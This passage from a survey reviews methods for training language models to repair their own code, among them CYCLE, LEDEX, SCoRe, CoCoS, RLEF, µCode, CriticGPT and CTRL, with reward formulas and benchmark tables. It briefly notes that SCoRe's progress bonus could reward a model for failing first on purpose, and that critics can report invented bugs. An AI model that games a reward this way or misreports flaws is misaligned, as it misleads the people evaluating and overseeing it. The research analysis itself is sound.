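*CYCLE* (Ding, Min and colleagues, 2024) trained four models with 350 million to 3 billion parameters to rewrite their faulty programs using the task description, the earlier program and the execution feedback. During training, a Past Generation Mask, also described in the survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), hides parts of the earlier program to keep the model from copying it and repeating its errors. Performance rose by up to 63.5%, almost certainly a relative figure for models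 this small. First programs stayed about as good as before or improved somewhat, so much of the gain evidently came from repair. The trained models also refined their code better than models with three times as many parameters.

CYCLE's models learn to write only the new program. Jiang, Li and colleagues, in *LEDEX* (2024), also trained models to explain the mistake first:

1. StarCoder and CodeLlama wrote 20 programs for each of about 12,000 training problems from MBPP, APPS and CodeContests. Tests identified 40,780 distinct wrong programs.
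2. GPT-3.5 received each wrong program with its error message or failed test, and wrote an explanation and a repair.
3. The researchers ran the repairs and kept the 13,735 that passed every test, along with their explanations.
4. They fine-tuned the models on these examples. The wrong programs appeared only as context, so that the models wouldn't learn to write them.
5. Reinforcement learning followed, with separate rewards for the repair and the explanation.

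The filter in step 3 checks only the code, so a wrong explanation can get through if a working repair follows it. The set is much larger than the 1,964 failed programs in İşcan's adapter experiment, which found no benefit from real errors.

The two rewards in step 5 are

Repair reward = 5 × (similarity to known correct repairs + share of tests passed) − 5

Explanation reward = (50 × similarity to good explanations − 35) / 3

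Both similarities run from 0 to 1 in practice, and "good explanations" are those that accompanied a successful repair of the same program. A repair that passes every test and has a similarity of 0.6 earns 5 × 1.6 − 5 = 3. An explanation with a similarity of 0.85 earns 2.5. Because the rewards are separate, a sound explanation doesn't lose credit when a bad repair follows it. However, similarity is a crude measure of whether an explanation is true. "The list still contains duplicates" and "the list no longer contains duplicates" would probably score as very similar.

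The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval for CodeLlama-7B, which explained each failure and then tried once to repair it. In the last two rows, a different teacher replaces GPT-3.5 in step 2.

| Training | First program | After repair | Added by repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 40.1 | 5.9 |
| Supervised, GPT-3.5's repairs | 37.0 | 53.0 | 16.0 |
| Supervised and reinforcement, GPT-3.5's repairs | 39.4 | 55.8 | 16.5 |
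| Supervised and reinforcement, CodeLlama-34B's repairs | 39.6 | 48.5 | 8.9 |
| Supervised and reinforcement, the model's own repairs | 39.9 | 46.9 | 7.0 |

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, the final score rose by 15.7 points, of which 5.1 came from better first programs and 10.6 from better repair. On MBPP, whose training problems were part of the data, better first programs accounted for 8.3 points of the 14.5-point gain. The supervised stage produced most of the improvement in both cases.

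The choice of teacher affected repair much more than first programs. A model trained on its own successful repairs improved its first programs about as much as models with other teachers did, but repair added only 7.0 points, compared with 5.9 before training. Much of LEDEX's repair skill therefore seems to come from GPT-3.5.

### Why imitating corrections can fail

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a model to correct itself without a teacher and without test results at the time of use. The model answers, is told that there might be an error, and answers again. They first tried supervised training with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, using two datasets. One contained the model's own successful corrections, and the other paired its wrong answers with right ones to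 the same problem. They also made a version of each that included examples in which a right answer stays right. The figures are percentages of all problems.

| Training data | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful corrections, plus right answers kept | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
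| Paired answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Paired answers, plus right answers kept | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last row shows an extreme case of what Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse. The model learned to give one good answer and then leave it unchanged. This is a reasonable way to fit the training data, since repeating a right answer is easier to learn than finding an error.

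The other problem is distribution shift. The examples contain mistakes the model made before training, but training changes which mistakes it makes. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model on paired answers, it became steadily better at correcting the stored answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

The same thing happened with code. Training on pairs raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing a fixed set of PaLM 2's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the model had to revise its own programs on HumanEval, its score fell from 56.1% on the first attempt to 54.3% on the second. Testing it only on other models' bugs would not have revealed this drop.

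### SCoRe: reinforcement learning in two stages

Reinforcement learning removes the distribution shift because the model always trains on its current mistakes, but this alone doesn't prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved together and the model soon stopped changing the first one. Their method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages.

In the first stage, the model tries to maximise

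r₂ − β₂ × (drift of the first answer)

Here r₂ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if wrong. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. A large β₂ keeps the first answers close to the starting model's, so the model can raise its reward only by improving the second. This separates the two answers before the main training begins.

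The second stage trains both answers:

r₁ + r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁) − β₁ × (drift of both answers)

The term with α is a bonus for progress. The table leaves out drift and uses α = 2 as an example.

| First and second answers | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 3 |
| Right, right | 2 | 2 |
| Right, wrong | 1 | −1 |

Without the bonus, a model receives the same total reward for fixing a wrong answer as for breaking a right one. With the bonus, breaking a right answer earns less than being wrong on both turns, but the model also has an incentive to fail first and then succeed. According to Cho and colleagues, SCoRe calculates the reward for each turn independently. This should limit the incentive, because a wrong first answer then earns no reward of its own.

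For code, the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, again without showing it any test results:

| Method | First program right | Second program right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.7 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Self-Refine prompts | 53.7 | 52.5 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| Supervised, paired programs | 56.1 | 54.3 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

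After SCoRe training, the coding model's first programs solved two fewer of the 164 problems than before, so the whole improvement came from revision. The model fixed 25 programs and broke five when revising, and training had mainly taught it to fix wrong programs. On MATH, by contrast, first answers improved by 7.4 points, to 60.0%. Revision then added 4.4 points, whereas before training it had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points. Nearly all of this change in the effect of revision came from the model breaking fewer right answers.

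Both parts of the method contributed. On MATH, revision added only 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus.

### CoCoS: a reward for models of about a billion parameters

When Cho and colleagues applied SCoRe's first stage to Qwen2.5-1.5B, training collapsed and the reward fell to zero. They attribute this to the model's tendency to repeat itself. If the second program is nearly a copy of the first, a penalty that limits how much training can change the first also limits changes to the second. To test this, they fine-tuned a version of the model to write two different programs, and its training did not collapse.

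Their own method, CoCoS, drops the special penalty and changes the reward. For two attempts it is

R = γ × r₁ + (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests that each program passes, so partial progress counts. The researchers set γ = 0.5, which simplifies the formula to r₂ − 0.5 × r₁.

For example, `second_largest` might have four tests, two of them with inputs that repeat the largest number. The version without `set` passes only the other two, so r₁ is 0.5. If the model then adds `set`, the reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If it repeats the faulty program, the reward is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. A model that is right both times gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and one that replaces the right program with the faulty one gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

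The formula still gives a higher reward for fixing a bug (0.75) than for avoiding it (0.5). Copying probably keeps the first program from getting worse, because when a model mostly repeats its work, a better first program means a better second one. First programs did get worse during training with γ = 0, which rewards only the difference between the two programs. With γ = 1, which rewards only the second program, the model didn't learn to correct itself.

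The next table gives results on MBPP, where "before" is the original model with three worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | First program, before | First program, after | Added by revision, before | Added by revision, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.8 | 45.0 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 46.4 | 48.2 | −0.4 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.6 | 57.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

Qwen and DeepSeek-Coder learned to revise, while Llama mostly learned to write better first programs. Llama would look like the most successful of the three if we compared only their final scores.

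Cho and colleagues' baseline makes the gains look larger. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned each model on another dataset to make it output code in a usable format, and the fine-tuned Qwen model solved only 9.0% of MBPP without examples. Most of the increase from 9.0% to 45.0% therefore recovers what the original model could already do with three examples. Revision improved by either measure. On HumanEval, which wasn't part of the training, revision added less than on MBPP for Qwen (3.0 points) and DeepSeek-Coder (2.4), but more for Llama (5.5).

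### RLEF: learning to use test results

SCoRe and CoCoS withhold test results from the model. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, trained Llama 3.1 models to use them. The name stands for reinforcement learning from execution feedback. The model has up to three attempts at a competition problem from CodeContests, and after each failure it sees the public tests that failed. The conversation ends when the public tests pass or the attempts run out, and hidden tests then determine the reward:

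- 1 if the final program passes every test
- −1 if it fails any test
- −0.2 for any response that doesn't contain valid code

As in SCoRe, a penalty limits drift from the starting model.

Training raised the pass 1@3 score on CodeContests from 10.5% to 16.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 27.5% to 40.1% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning both models to imitate 313,639 successful conversations from the larger one didn't work here either, leaving the scores at 10.0% and 27.2%.

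Before RLEF training, the models made small edits and often returned the same program despite the feedback, which is the anchoring that Verma measured in smaller models. After it, they made larger changes and recovered more often from every kind of error. To test whether the larger changes were just more varied guesses, Gehring and colleagues replaced the feedback with test output from a wrong solution to an unrelated problem, but still ended the conversation when the real public tests passed.

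With this random feedback, pass@1 fell, and it fell further as the number of turns increased, while pass@10 fell only slightly. The trained models therefore use the content of the feedback to repair particular faults, but given enough conversations, they can also find a solution by trying different programs.

Gehring and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model without any feedback, asking it three times for a program. It reached 10.9%, at most half a point better than the original model. But that run also removed the rule that stops when the public tests pass, so the model could break a program that already worked. The random-feedback test is therefore better evidence that the messages themselves matter.

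### µCode: single-step rewards and a learned verifier

In RLEF, the model has to learn from one reward at the end which of its three attempts helped. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, avoid this by treating each turn separately. This works because the model can still write the correct program in its next turn whatever has gone wrong so far, a property they call one-step recoverability. In theory, small errors in imitation then grow in proportion to the number of turns, rather than to its square as in the worst case.

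Their method, µCode, repeats four steps:

1. The generator, the model that writes the programs, attempts each training problem over several turns.
2. A second model, the verifier, learns from the test results to score right programs above wrong ones.
3. For each problem, the verifier picks the best program written so far.
4. The generator learns to produce that program from every point in its earlier conversations.

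Step 4 sets the same target for the first turn as for later turns, so it can improve the first programs as easily as the repairs. In use, the generator writes five candidates per turn. The system ranks those that pass the public tests first and uses the verifier to break ties.

These are the percentages solved by two Llama models with up to three turns:

| Method | 1B, MBPP | 1B, HumanEval | 8B, MBPP | 8B, HumanEval |
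|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program, no training | 36.5 | 28.0 | 52.1 | 59.8 |
| One candidate per turn, no training | 38.9 | 29.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 |
| One candidate per turn, µCode | 37.9 | 35.4 | 62.3 | 57.9 |
| Five candidates per turn, untrained generator | 48.5 | 34.3 | 68.1 | 61.2 |
| Five candidates per turn, µCode | 50.7 | 41.7 | 68.8 | 62.2 |

Generating more candidate programs usually helped more than training the generator. The verifier's contribution was also modest when public tests were available: with µCode's generator, using it alongside those tests raised scores by 0.1 to 3.1 points. The verifier is more useful when there are no public tests. For the smaller model on MBPP, choosing a candidate by the verifier alone scored 45.1%, compared with 37.9% for choosing at random.

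### CriticGPT: training on inserted bugs

The critic can also be a separate model. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to help the people who rate ChatGPT's code. The paper addresses the scalable-oversight problem that Saunders and colleagues studied with summaries.

It is hard to rate a critique without knowing what is wrong with the code. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and to describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. They then compared several critiques of the altered program, without knowing who or what had written them, and rated each from 1 to 7 on these points:

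- whether it caught the inserted bug
- whether it covered all the serious problems
- whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints
- how helpful it was overall

A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and CriticGPT was trained with reinforcement learning to score well on it. Critics trained without the inserted bugs were much worse, probably because raters agreed less when they had no known bug to refer to.

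CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Inserted bugs tend to be more severe and harder to spot than natural ones, so the result for inserted bugs doesn't apply directly to ordinary code.

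A critic that lists more problems catches more bugs but also makes more false claims. McAleese and colleagues control this with a search that generates 28 critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

Raising the bonus makes critiques longer and more complete, but they also contain more invented bugs. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques found about as many problems as the model alone and made fewer false claims, though still more than contractors who worked without help.

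The study measured whether critiques were accurate and useful to raters, but not whether a model could use them to repair the code or whether better ratings improved ChatGPT.

### CTRL: rewarding the critic for a successful revision

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses closed-loop evaluation as the training signal. Its critic, CTRL, reads a program and writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, then revises the program. The critic's reward is 1 if the revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to rate the critique.

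Training begins with supervised examples. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B writes critiques using hints based on test results. If a program fails every test, for instance, the hint is to start from scratch. The researchers then train the critic to produce the same critiques without the hints.

In the reinforcement stage, the critic writes a group of critiques for the same program, and each one's score depends on how the others did:

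advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one critique in four leads to a working program, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful critique gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and the others get about −0.6. If all four succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero, so the critic learns only from programs for which some critiques succeed and others fail.

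The results on CodeContests use Qwen2.5-Coder to write and revise the programs. The critics had no test results except where the table says so.

| Feedback | Right after revision | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 7.9 | – | – |
| Raw test results | 9.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Self-critique | 8.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Self-critique with test results | 11.8 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
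| Critic after supervised stage | 8.4 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| CTRL, one round | 11.8 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| CTRL, three rounds | 15.2 | 8.1 | 0.9 |

The first programs are the same in every comparison, so the entire gain comes from repairing them. After one round, CTRL did as well without test results as the untrained critic did with them.

The supervised stage raised the critic's macro F1, a combined measure of accuracy in recognising right and wrong programs, from 61.2 to 68.6. Yet its critiques were no more useful for revision than before training. Reinforcement learning then made them more useful but added only 0.5 to macro F1, so an open-loop score like macro F1 would have shown almost none of that improvement.

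### Trained repair against fresh attempts

RLEF offers the clearest comparison at equal cost. Gehring and colleagues gave each model either three independent programs or one conversation with up to three, and scored both with pass 1@3:

| Model and benchmark | Fresh, before | Repair, before | Fresh, after | Repair, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, CodeContests | 11.8 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| 70B, CodeContests | 26.2 | 27.4 | 30.3 | 40.1 |
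| 8B, HumanEval+ | 65.3 | 63.9 | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| 70B, HumanEval+ | 73.2 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| 8B, MBPP+ | 58.3 | 60.5 | 57.0 | 63.1 |
| 70B, MBPP+ | 66.9 | 70.2 | 67.6 | 72.2 |

After training, repairs score higher than fresh programs in every row of the table. The 8-billion-parameter model became worse at writing fresh programs on CodeContests, but its repairs beat even the original model's fresh programs, by 4.2 points. On HumanEval+, the 70-billion-parameter model's repairs led its fresh programs by 1.8 points both before and after training, so training improved its programs in general and not repair in particular.

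The table uses a temperature of 0.2, which favours repair. At a temperature of 1.0, with ten submissions and various budgets, the trained models still did better with three or five turns than with independent programs. The original 8-billion-parameter model, by contrast, mostly did better with independent programs. The advantage of training shrinks with many attempts. With 100 programs and ten submissions, training raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score on CodeContests from 50.3% to 54.5%, a third of the gain it brought with three programs. Gehring and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model's programs less diverse.

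LEDEX's published scores allow a rough comparison between repairing a program and sampling a second one. A model's pass@1 and pass@10 limit the possible range of its pass@2, the share of problems it would solve with two fresh programs. For untrained CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval, that range is 40% to 52%, and one program with a repair solved 40.1%, near the bottom. For the model trained on GPT-3.5's repairs, the range is 44% to 57%, and repair reached 55.8%, near the top. Training probably made repair better than sampling a second program on HumanEval, where it had been worse, although Jiang and colleagues used the grading tests as feedback. On MBPP, the trained model solved 57.9% with repair, in the middle of a range from 50% to 63%, so the comparison is inconclusive.

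µCode's best results take up to 15 programs per problem, and the main comparison has no run with 15 fresh ones. Jain and colleagues do show that training helps when both generators get the same number of candidates, but this leaves open whether the turns are worth having.

Without tests, however, generating a second program from scratch doesn't help, because it is no more likely to be right than the first and the system can't tell which to keep. The gains from SCoRe and CoCoS therefore aren't just the benefit of a second chance. In mathematics, where a system can choose by majority vote, Kumar and colleagues compared fresh answers with revised ones, using 32 answers per problem. Voting among 32 fresh answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5.

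In a simulation by Xie and colleagues, critique did better than independent sampling, but they assumed that each round of critique would fix 15% or 30% of the wrong programs. In the CodeContests experiment, CTRL's first round fixed 4.7 of every 92 wrong programs, or about 5%. Sampling a new program instead would solve at most 8% of those failures, and fewer if the problems differ much in difficulty, so the two methods are far closer than in the simulation.

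A more recent method, *ReflexiCoder* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to train a model to review and correct its code within a single response, again without running anything. The trained model uses about 40% fewer tokens than its base model when both work iteratively, mainly because its reasoning is half as long. This weakens one objection to repair, which is that the tokens used for explanations could generate several new programs instead. The model reviews its code exactly once in almost every case, so it seems to have learned a fixed routine more than how to judge which programs need review.

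Comparisons that give each method the same compute at the time of use also leave out the compute used in training. RLEF took about 20 hours on 288 Nvidia H100 processors for the 8-billion-parameter model and on 2,304 for the 70-billion-parameter one. A developer who serves millions of requests can spread that compute across them, but someone running a small model on a laptop depends on others having done the training.
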